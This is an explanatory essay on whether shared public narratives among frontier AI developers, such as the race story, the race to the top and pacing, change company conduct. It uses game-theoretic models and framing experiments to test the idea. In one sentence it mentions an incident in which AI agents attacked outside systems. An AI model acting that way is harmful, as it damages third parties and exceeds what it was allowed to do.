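# Shared narratives among AI developers and whether they change what companies do

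## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek compete with them. Several of their leaders warn that AI could do catastrophic harm, but their companies keep building more powerful models. The usual explanation is that any company that holds back loses ground to its competitors. Some people suspect that the companies also race partly because they all tell the same story, that AI is a race, and expect one another to act on it. If so, changing this public story could affect what the companies do more than changing their leaders' private opinions would.

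Katja Grace's *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) asks what prevents an agreement to hold back. She names four people who describe AI as a huge and imminent risk while building it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. An ordinary citizen could not arrange a joint pause, but these four have money, power and, in one case, a team world title in the negotiation game Diplomacy. If they talked and decided to pause together, Grace doubts that they would fail to persuade the other people they needed, or to work out how to verify and enforce the deal. Those people include China's leader, and she asks what makes him unreachable. Her post consists almost entirely of questions and offers no evidence that a deal would hold.

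Amodei has since named some obstacles in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that certain forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. He adds that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the passage on China.

A chief executive who wanted to slow down would also have to win the company's support. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a paper on who can influence a company's AI work. Managers write the policies and create oversight committees. Investors can vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell their shares or sue. Workers directly affect the systems' design and can put pressure on management. They can also leave, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. According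 to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI towards systems that people may be unable to control. "What the company wants" therefore means the wishes of several groups, which may conflict, and a claim about individual intentions has to specify whose intentions it means.

### Intentions, incentives, norms and narratives

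An intention is what a leader or employee privately wants the company to do. An incentive is what the company gains or loses from a choice, given what others do. The two can conflict. In an economic model from the University of Chicago, firms may each prefer a slower and safer race, but competition makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone.

A norm is a rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. Testing models for dangerous abilities is a norm among AI developers if they expect rivals, staff or the press to object if they skipped the tests, and test partly for that reason. Uniform behaviour alone does not show that a norm exists, since every developer might run the tests only because it finds the results useful.

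A shared narrative is a public account of what is happening and what sensible actors do. Companies repeat it and expect one another to act on it, and that expectation distinguishes it from a widely held opinion. A chief executive may privately think the account is wrong and still plan around it because everyone else seems to be doing so.

Common knowledge requires more than agreement. Everyone must know a fact, know that everyone else knows it, and so on. Five chief executives could all want to slow down, and each could suspect that the others do too, without any of them being willing to rely on it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier developers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote when he signed it that it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for ways to coordinate.

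### The stories in circulation

In the race narrative, AI is a contest won by whoever finishes first, so slowing down means losing. Axios reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". Bessent was describing a race between countries, but companies also describe themselves as racing one another.

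"Race to the top" is Anthropic's term for companies competing to be seen as safe, so that good practice spreads. Amodei contrasts it with a race to the bottom, in which commercial pressure makes the risks worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a common reading of "race to the top", that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. As Amodei describes it, companies continue training models but take adequate time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Berkowitz reports that the heads of four leading developers endorsed the idea within nine hours in September 2026.

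A company can tell more than one of these stories. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, contrasts a safety narrative, which calls for slowing down under global controls, with a national race narrative, which calls for speeding up alone. It finds that many of the big players want to believe both. Amodei acknowledges a related tension in Anthropic's own strategy, which is that a company in the lead can do more to pull others towards better practice, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes more harshly that Anthropic's example induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. Having two stories makes the claim harder to test, because a company can choose whichever suits a decision it has already made, and an observer will always find a story that matches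 what the company did.

### Why a story can be hard to contradict

In *Narrative Syncing* (2022), Anna Salamon proposed that term for sentences whose main purpose is to align how a group thinks or talks about something. Such sentences can sound like reports of fact. A child who announces that the sand is lava is setting the rules of a game. "We don't shout around here" can work in the same way, and so can "Colloquium is at 3pm on Wednesdays" when the speaker is founding the colloquium. "It will probably rain tomorrow" is different, because saying it has no effect on the weather.

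Salamon thinks the practice has real uses, since games need rules and seminars need a fixed hour. It causes problems when people mistake it for information or disguise it as such, because listeners may then change their beliefs about the world in response to a social move. It also has an effect Salamon calls "inquiry-dampening", in which people sense that a different answer would be unwelcome and stop giving their own. A child who objects that the sand does not look like lava is right but spoils the game. An employee at a start-up who doubts aloud that the product will succeed is in much the same position, because colleagues use the shared forecast to keep working together.

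"We are in a race" could work like this inside a frontier developer. It is phrased as an observation, but staff may also take it to mean that they are expected to hurry and that questioning the hurry is disloyal. Doubters then stay quiet, and their silence looks like agreement. The belief can even help to make itself true, since companies that hold it speed up and give their rivals a reason to do the same. Salamon's evidence is modest, though. The main example is a composite of conversations with people who asked for career advice at workshops on AI risk, and Salamon says the concepts still need checking. Social pressure on a dissenter is weak evidence by itself, because colleagues may just think the dissenter is wrong.

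The sentence leaves open whether racing benefits those who do it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines chess champions playing chess hard at an event that gives prizes only for checkers, so their play does not make it a chess tournament. She also imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. People use the race story to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination because rivals will never stop. Grace argues that both justifications require incentives that really do reward speed, and the fact that everyone is racing does not establish that such incentives exist.

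### Three readings of the claim

"Stories change what companies do" can mean at least three things. One is that a story may change what each company expects the others to do. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did has to guess their plans, and one of its few clues is the public account of what sensible companies do. Whether a better guess would change its choice depends on what it stands to gain or lose from each outcome.

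A story may also change companies' incentives. In an example from hiring, Amodei says many recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. They may do so without changing their values, because ignoring the practice now loses them recruits. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he doesn't name the companies or say how many cases there were. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but notes that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overrate its importance to recruits.

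Finally, a story may change what people want. An engineer who took the job for the technical problems may come to feel, after two years of hearing about the race, that beating a rival is a duty. Here the story works by changing intentions, so there is nearly no contrast between the two. The claim that stories matter more than intentions therefore has to rest mainly on how stories affect expectations or incentives.

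### The rival view

Incentives may produce the stories. Dave Karpf, who has spent years studying technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money". He thinks regulation changes what companies do because it changes what is profitable. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion when its chief executive called for a slower pace. The sums across the industry are large enough to make this view plausible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the share of the stock market tied to the AI narrative at roughly 40%.

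On this view, a company that profits from speed will find reasons why speed is unavoidable. The post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* calls company leaders' insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief". Critics also distrust what companies say about safety. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, says technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

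The rival view, that incentives determine what companies do, overlaps with the reading that shared stories work by changing costs and rewards. If recruits start to favour careful companies and a company responds, one side can credit the story that persuaded the recruits, while the other can credit the incentive their preference created. The two sides disagree about what would happen if the story changed but the financial incentives did not. Someone who holds the rival view expects the company to carry on as before, or to adopt the new story and drop it as soon as following it costs serious money.

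### What would count as evidence

The most useful evidence would be a company changing its conduct after the shared narrative changes, in a way that hurts its business, while its leaders' private views stay the same. The order matters because a narrative that appears after a decision may only be a justification for it. The harm to the business matters because a delayed release or a lost contract is harder to fake than a statement, which binds no one. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, applied this standard when, as Berkowitz recounts, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If the leaders' private views had also changed, that could explain the new conduct instead.

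Elizabeth Levy Paluck's *Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media* (2009) reports a field experiment in Rwanda that comes close to this design. For a year, one group listened to a radio soap opera about reducing prejudice and violence, while a control group listened to one about health. The prejudice drama changed listeners' perceptions of social norms and their behaviour in matters such as open dissent, trust and cooperation, but it had little effect on their personal beliefs. J-PAL's *Using Media to Change Norms and Behaviors in Post-Genocide Rwanda*, which summarises a companion study of 556 people, likewise reports little effect on individual beliefs and attitudes. So a public story can change behaviour without first changing private beliefs. However, unlike competing companies, the listeners did not risk losing a market by cooperating first. Paluck also found that group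 discussion and emotion played a part, so hearing the message may not have been enough.

Each reading of the claim implies a different sign to look for:

| What the story changes | What should then happen |
|---|---|
| Expectations about rivals | A public announcement moves companies more than the same message sent to each in private |
| Costs and rewards | Companies respond once recruits, customers or officials do, even if they learn nothing new about their rivals |
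| What people want | Conduct changes even where no outsider can see it |

The words "more than individual intentions" are the hardest part to test. Suppose a researcher scores how far companies slow down (C) and explains it by the public story in favour of slowing (N), the leaders' private wish to slow (I), the money at stake (M) and everything else (e):

C = aN + bI + cM + e

When N and I are measured on the same scale, the claim is that a is larger than b. But leaders tend to say what they believe and to believe what people around them say, so N and I are correlated. If the correlation is r, and M is unrelated to both, the variance of the estimates of a and b grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.9, a researcher needs about 5.3 times as many observations for the same precision. Few observations are available, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and their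 public story has changed only a few times.

Even with more data, the effect of a shared narrative would sometimes be hard to separate from the effect of a leader's own intentions. A leader may slow down only if she both wants to and expects rivals to follow. Her decision then depends on both her intentions and the shared story about rivals, and neither can be given a separate share of the credit. Private views are also hard to observe. Amodei's essays are among the best evidence of what he thinks, but they are also an attempt to change the public story. In September 2026 he wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that AI development must slow down, citing faster progress and an incident in which AI agents attacked outside systems. Legislators were demanding action at the time, with elections 51 days away. His stated conviction, the industry's story and the political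 incentives all shifted within the same few months, so any of them could explain a later slowdown.

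## What game theory says about when a story can change behaviour

A leader may be willing to slow down only if her rivals do, but she has to choose without knowing what they will do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives a way to calculate how confident she would need to be that they will slow down, and to identify situations where no amount of confidence would be enough.

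### Two labs and two games

Suppose two labs each choose to pace or to race without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are one lab's scores for each outcome, counting everything it cares about, from profit to the risk of a disaster. The other lab's scores mirror them.

| | The other lab paces | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab paces | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 | 2 |

A lab that is sure its rival will pace should pace too, since it gets 4 by pacing and 3 by racing. If it is sure its rival will race, it should race, since it gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

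A lab is rarely sure whether its rival will pace. If it puts the probability at p, its expected payoff is 4p from pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. So a lab that puts the probability at 60% races. If it then believes a story that raises its estimate to 70%, it paces, even though its values and payoffs haven't changed.

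Labs can also get stuck racing in this game. If both race, each correctly expects the other to race, and neither gains by stopping alone. They may keep racing indefinitely, although each would get 4 instead of 2 if both stopped.

If the payoff for racing against a pacer rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because whoever finishes first takes most of the market, racing pays 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That exceeds the 4p from pacing by 2 − p, which is at least 1 because p cannot be more than 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, though both do better if neither races than if both do. A lab races even when it is certain its rival will pace. A story about what rivals will do therefore has no effect, even if it is true and everyone believes it.

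Adding labs makes coordination harder in the first game too. Suppose there are five labs. A lab that paces gets 4 if all the others pace and 0 if any of them races. A lab that races gets 3 if the other four all pace and 2 otherwise. Each lab now needs to be at least 2/3 confident that all four others will pace. If they decide independently and each paces with probability q, this requires q⁴ ≥ 2/3, so q must be at least about 90%. Four rivals who are each 80% likely to pace will all do so only 41% of the time.

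This result depends heavily on the assumption that the labs choose independently. If the other four base their choices on the same public account, they will tend to pace together or race together. In the extreme case where they always make the same choice, each needs to be only 67% likely to pace. A public story could therefore link the labs' choices in a way that separate private assurances could not. The race narrative can link them just as well, but in favour of racing.

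### Rewards for pacing

A campaigner could try to change companies' payoffs as well as their beliefs about rivals. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust that others will cooperate, which corresponds to p in the example. The other four correspond to the payoffs: more value in mutual cooperation, less loss from cooperating alone, less gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a worse result when nobody cooperates.

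Suppose a lab in the same prisoner's dilemma gets a reward r for pacing, whatever its rival does. The reward might be better recruits, loyal customers or lighter regulation. Pacing now pays 4p + r, which is at least the 2 + 3p from not pacing when p ≥ 2 − r. If r is below 1, the lab does better not to pace, whatever it believes about its rival. If r is between 1 and 2, the game becomes a stag hunt. At r = 1.5, for example, the lab should pace if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to. If r is above 2, it should pace regardless. An incentive too small to secure pacing by itself can therefore still make the lab's choice depend on what it expects its rival to do, and a story about rivals can change that choice only when r is between 1 and 2.

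In Amodei's race to the top, r comes partly from recruits who turn down a company and tell it which practice decided their choice. He says customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it is decentralised. He is an interested party, since he uses the mechanism to explain why founding Anthropic reduced the risk from AI. r is plausibly above zero and large enough to make a rival publish a safety policy, but it is much less clear whether it would make a company give up a lead.

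Another weakness of the mechanism is that recruits who choose the most careful lab reward it for standing out, so the reward shrinks as rivals copy the practice. Suppose pacing earns a lab an extra 2.5 while its rival races, but nothing extra once both pace. A lab then does better by pacing if its rival races (2.5 instead of 2) and by racing if its rival paces (5 instead of 4). The likely result is one careful lab and one fast one. For all labs to pace, part of the reward has to remain after they have all adopted the practice, or recruits have to avoid any lab that abandons it.

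Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied rewards and punishments in a race that lasts many rounds. Safe teams pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams move at a higher speed s but may lose everything in a disaster, and teams tend to copy whoever is doing well. When the prize is large and close, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster:

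- Below 1 − 1/s, even the group as a whole does better by skipping precautions.
- Above 1 − 1/(3s), teams settle on safety without any help.
- In between, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

If unsafe teams are 50% faster than safe ones, the troublesome range of risk runs from 33% to 78%. Adding teams that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move does not help, although such reciprocity often sustains cooperation in other repeated games. In the model, a safe team can also punish an unsafe one, for instance by reporting it to the press or refusing to collaborate, which slows both teams down. This reduces unsafe conduct even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. But punishment can also suppress fast development when the risk is low and speed would have been better for all, so Han and colleagues favour rewards where nobody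 knows how large the risk is. In their model a disaster ruins only the team that took the risk, which fits a faulty product better than a catastrophe that would hit every company.

Some companies also have more influence than others. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks in which a few players have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour fell in almost all conditions, whereas evenly connected grids made hardly any difference. They suggest that regulators could change a whole population's behaviour by influencing a well-connected minority. However, they used between 100 and 1,024 players, and the result may not apply to a handful of frontier developers that all watch one another.

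### What talk alone can do

Cheap talk means statements that bind no one and do not themselves change the payoffs. Suppose a lab in the first game announces that it will pace. A lab that secretly intends to race would make the same announcement, since racing gets it 3 if its rival paces and only 2 if its rival races. The rival therefore learns nothing from the announcement about what the lab intends. The economist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about a game with the same structure. But a lab that expects to be believed does best by keeping its word, which gets it 4 instead of 3. Theory alone does not settle whether people would act on such a promise, so that has to be tested in laboratory experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival has no reason to believe the promise, because a lab that was believed would gain by breaking it.

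Much of the talk about an AI race comes from people who do not run a lab, such as officials, investors and commentators. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, 2012) models such outsiders. Two players each choose a hawkish or dovish action without knowing how inclined the other is to fight. Before they choose, a third party with extreme views sends a public message that does not directly affect anyone's payoff.

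The effect of an outsider's message depends on how the players respond to each other. If aggression by one player makes the other more aggressive, as in a stag hunt, a hawkish outsider can send a message that makes both more aggressive and leaves them worse off. A dovish outsider cannot influence them, because it would call for calm whatever it knew, so the players learn nothing from its message. If each player instead prefers to back down when the other is aggressive, a dovish outsider can make one player more dovish, though the other becomes more hawkish. A hawkish outsider has no influence in this case.

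Baliga and Sjöström's model suggests that if the labs are in a stag hunt, outsiders can talk them into a race more easily than out of one. A call for restraint would need something to make it informative, such as a sacrifice by the speaker or a way for others to check what the labs are doing. But Baliga and Sjöström designed the model for states and extremists, and nobody has measured how closely AI companies fit it.

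### Models of the AI race

Economists and others have built several models of AI development. None explicitly includes a story, but they differ in how much a company's choice depends on what it expects others to do.

In one of the earliest, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, have each team choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The highest scorer builds AI first and succeeds with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also feel a degree of enmity e towards one another, from 0, when they do not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

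s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1,

where n is the number of teams and μ is the importance of capability relative to risk-taking. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the figure rises to 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, it falls to zero.

A race narrative can also do harm by making people hostile to a rival, which changes what they want. If people inside a company come to feel that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, they will accept more risk to prevent it, even if their forecast of the rival's behaviour stays the same.

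The number of competitors also matters in newer work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. On this account, a chief executive can sincerely believe AGI is dangerous and still build it, and persuading more chief executives of the danger would not stop them.

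Models differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down alone. According to UChicago Harris, if a company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a weaker response. In its model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. If all three followed a rule limiting how much computing power they devote to research, this would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

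Gan's estimate that the contest for a commercial prize accounts for most of the speed depends on how the model is set up, so it offers only limited support for the view that incentives drive the race. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and that a full-speed race carries a 75% risk. At that speed, another month of delay would lower the accumulated hazard by 8.3% on Gan's scale. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses can justify passing up a reduction of only 0.75%, and Gan makes the contest strong enough to account for the rest. If labs raced partly because they wrongly believed that speed was to their advantage, the same gap would appear, and the model would count it as part of the prize.

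Expectations have the clearest role in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at a fixed rate g. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on a summary measure of the risk from racing, the effective hazard:

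| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a permanent race |

In the middle range, the same firms, with the same profits and facing the same danger, may end up either racing or pacing. One of the paper's examples has limits of 0.5 and 1 and an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then pace too, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If the rival will race whatever happens, the slowdown earns the leader about 1.5% less than racing on. The leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, so a shared narrative could be decisive. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain.

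Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its newest models for a while can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Over part of the range, pacing survives only when this delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can instead raise the risk. In their model, with μ at 1, two hostile teams cause a disaster two-thirds of the time when they know each other's capability, compared with half the time when they know nothing. The results are compatible because the information is different and is used differently. Armstrong's teams choose once, and knowing that a rival is close tempts them to cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace and respond if it has not.

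*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which each firm suspects that its rival may be of a type that never stops. If trust between the firms is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, and at high levels, endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely. Bessent's claim in September that China will never pause is about the probability that a rival is of the type that never stops. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop has a reason to wait for the rival to go first.

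### Which game the companies are in

Game theory makes Grace's distinction between people who are racing and a situation that rewards racing more precise. An observer who sees two labs racing cannot tell whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because both labs racing is an equilibrium in either game. The labs may also be racing by mistake. If pacing gives each lab a better outcome whatever its rival does, they resemble Grace's chess champions at a checkers event, and the story that needs to change is the one about what winning the race would bring.

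AI leaders' statements suggest that their companies are in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei said, "I would prefer that." In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would want to carry on even if all its rivals had stopped. However, neither man had to give anything up to give these answers, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

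The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, tries to settle the matter by calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone wins W if it keeps control and loses D if it does not, and the probability of losing control is P. Building alone then pays (1 − P)W − PD, which is worse than a joint pause when

P > W/(W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10% chance of disaster, and Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities at least that high. Above the threshold, neither side wants to build if the other refrains, but each still wants to build if the other does, so the game is a stag hunt. The result depends heavily on the ratio, since the threshold rises to 50% if disaster is only as bad as winning is good. One commenter pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence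 will cure ageing may personally value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold for that leader.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that the size of a catastrophe deters nobody, because the harm would fall on every player and so drops out of each one's decision about when to deploy. The payoff example shows when this happens. If a loss d is subtracted from every outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in which at least one lab races, pacing becomes the better choice when p ≥ 2/(1 + d), so a loss of 2 brings back the stag hunt and its threshold of 2/3. Subtracting d from all four outcomes, including the one in which both labs pace, changes nothing. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore restrain the labs only if they would avoid it by holding back together. If some other developer would build the dangerous system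 anyway, they would bear the loss whatever they did.

Those who expect a race to continue usually stress the danger of secret defection. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act. A side that discovers its rival's secret project after the system is running cannot retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects any arms-control agreement to be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. The post replies that neither side wants to break out of a stag hunt if it trusts the other to comply, but concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

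In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue, mainly to states, that racing is not in anyone's interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because haste raises the risk of misaligned AI and nuclear conflict and leaves less time for safety research. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centre, and the winner could lose control of its own system.

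The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is right in a strict sense, but the revised numbers still give an actor very little reason to hold back. If its rival holds back, both choices have the same payoff, and if its rival races, racing has a payoff 1 higher. An actor with any doubt about its rival should therefore race. The paper warns against putting much weight on the exact figures. If the payoff for racing alone were slightly below 3, the game would become a stag hunt, but an actor would still need to be very confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

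In addition to the table, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race, partly by convincing them that mutual restraint is impossible. The belief in a race may therefore be self-fulfilling. They are more confident that racing changes how opponents perceive their incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves. They suggest that verification, sanctions and, more cautiously, deterrence could make restraint safer. These measures would change the payoffs as well as the beliefs.

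## Laboratory experiments on labels, expectations and races

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting (the equivalent of racing) always gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating, so in theory a story about what the other side will do should not change the player's choice. Psychologists and economists have tested this by changing the game's name while keeping its payoffs the same.

### One game with two names

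The experiment closest to the claim about AI companies is by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*. They had 48 male Stanford undergraduates play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Half the students heard it called the Wall Street Game and half the Community Game. Dormitory advisers who knew the students had predicted who would cooperate. According to a summary, Coconote's *The Name of the Game* (2025), these predictions did not match what the students did, but the name had a significant effect. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews experiments of this kind, puts cooperation 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community label. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* describes cooperation as more than twice as likely under that label.

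Liberman and colleagues repeated the experiment in Hebrew with Israeli air force trainees, whose instructors made the predictions. The blog post *Paper* (2012) reports a first-round gap between labels of roughly 30 to 40 points or more in both groups. The people making the predictions expected a much smaller gap, only 15 to 20 points even when they had to consider both labels.

The label clearly mattered more than reputation, but the advisers may have misjudged what students wanted. The 2023 review also reports a new experiment in Zurich that measured participants' own preferences. The 188 participants divided money between themselves and a stranger, then played a game in which group members could contribute to a shared fund. How closely their contributions tracked their earlier generosity depended on the game's label. Under the Community label, people who had been more generous to the stranger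 contributed more to the fund (a correlation of 0.64), while under the Wall Street label the link was weak (0.21) and could have been due to chance.

### Whether labels change wishes or expectations

A game's name could make people want to cooperate, or it could make them expect others to cooperate. *Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) separated the two. When both players chose at the same time, cooperation was 18.5 points higher in the Community Game than in the Stock Market Game. The researchers then had one player move first and showed that move to the other. The second player no longer had to guess, but would still feel any extra wish to cooperate that the name had created. The gap between the labels disappeared, as it did when only one of the two players controlled her own move.

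*Investigating Dishonesty* also cites evidence from dictator games, in which one person divides a sum and the other has no say, so the divider doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Dreber and colleagues found that labels made no difference in these games. Chang and colleagues did find an effect when they described the game to American Democrats and Republicans in terms of taxes, so a label tied to someone's political identity may work differently.

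Expectations should still be irrelevant in a prisoner's dilemma if players care only about their own money, but most people care about more than that. In the Zurich experiment, between 60% and 77% of participants under each label were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. The monetary payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, but a person who dislikes exploiting a cooperative partner is playing something closer to a stag hunt, where expectations can decide the outcome. Whether the result carries over to AI companies therefore depends partly on whether a company has this preference. A chief executive might have it, but a fund that owns shares in the company probably doesn't.

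*Playing a different game* (Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, 2020) disputes that labels work through expectations. In its two experiments, with 1,615 people in total, how far players thought their interests conflicted with their partner's explained the label's effect, while their beliefs about the partner and their preferences did not. When the researchers changed this perception of conflict separately from the label, cooperation changed too. On this account, a label changes what sort of situation people think they are in. The race narrative could likewise lead a company to believe that a rival's gain must be its own loss.

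### How well the effect holds up

Later results are mixed. The 2023 review lists experiments that compared a communal name with a commercial one, including Brandts and Schwieren (2009) and De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015). Brandts and Schwieren used a group game, so their figure is a share of the money players could contribute.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra cooperation under the communal name (points) |
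|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues | 48 | +34.6 |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | 448 | +18.5 |
| Columbus and colleagues | 1,615 in two experiments | +10.7 in one; no effect in the other |
| Brandts and Schwieren | 93 | −0.5 |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | 52 | −8.9 |

The most famous result shows the largest effect but comes from the smallest sample. If a third of 24 people cooperate when the game has one name and two-thirds of another 24 cooperate when it has a different name, the difference is 33 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27 points either way. An effect of 10 to 20 points is a safer guess for simple two-player games. Columbus and colleagues found the effect when players had to choose between cooperating and defecting, but not when they could choose any degree of cooperation. Companies face the second kind of choice when they decide how much to spend on safety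 or how long to delay a release.

The effect of a label can also reverse. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports a repeated game in which one player moved first, and contributions were higher under the Wall Street name. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of one another and what they thought others expected of them. This fits Ellingsen's explanation, but it also means that nobody can predict a story's effect from its wording alone. A campaigner who replaces "race" with "shared challenge" would need to know what companies will infer about their rivals from the new phrase.

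Repetition may make labels matter more. In Zurich, the name made no difference when participants made a single decision. They then played ten rounds in groups of four, each with 20 points per round to keep or contribute. Contributions began at similar levels but diverged, averaging 11.2 points under the Community name and 7.4 under the Wall Street name, where they had fallen to 4.6 by the last round. The Community name mainly helped people already inclined to be generous keep giving. Self-interested players cut their contributions under every label. However, each label had only two sessions, and players changed groups within a session every round, so a few selfish players could have lowered a large share of the Wall Street results.

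Enforcement may also matter. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game* describes two experiments that gave the choices moral names. The names raised cooperation only in the experiment where partners punished a player who defected against them. Another difference between the experiments may explain this result, but it fits the idea that norms depend partly on expected disapproval.

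### Correcting mistaken beliefs about other people

Labels give people a hint of what others will do. Researchers can also tell people directly what others think. Telling them should have the greatest effect under pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others don't share it.

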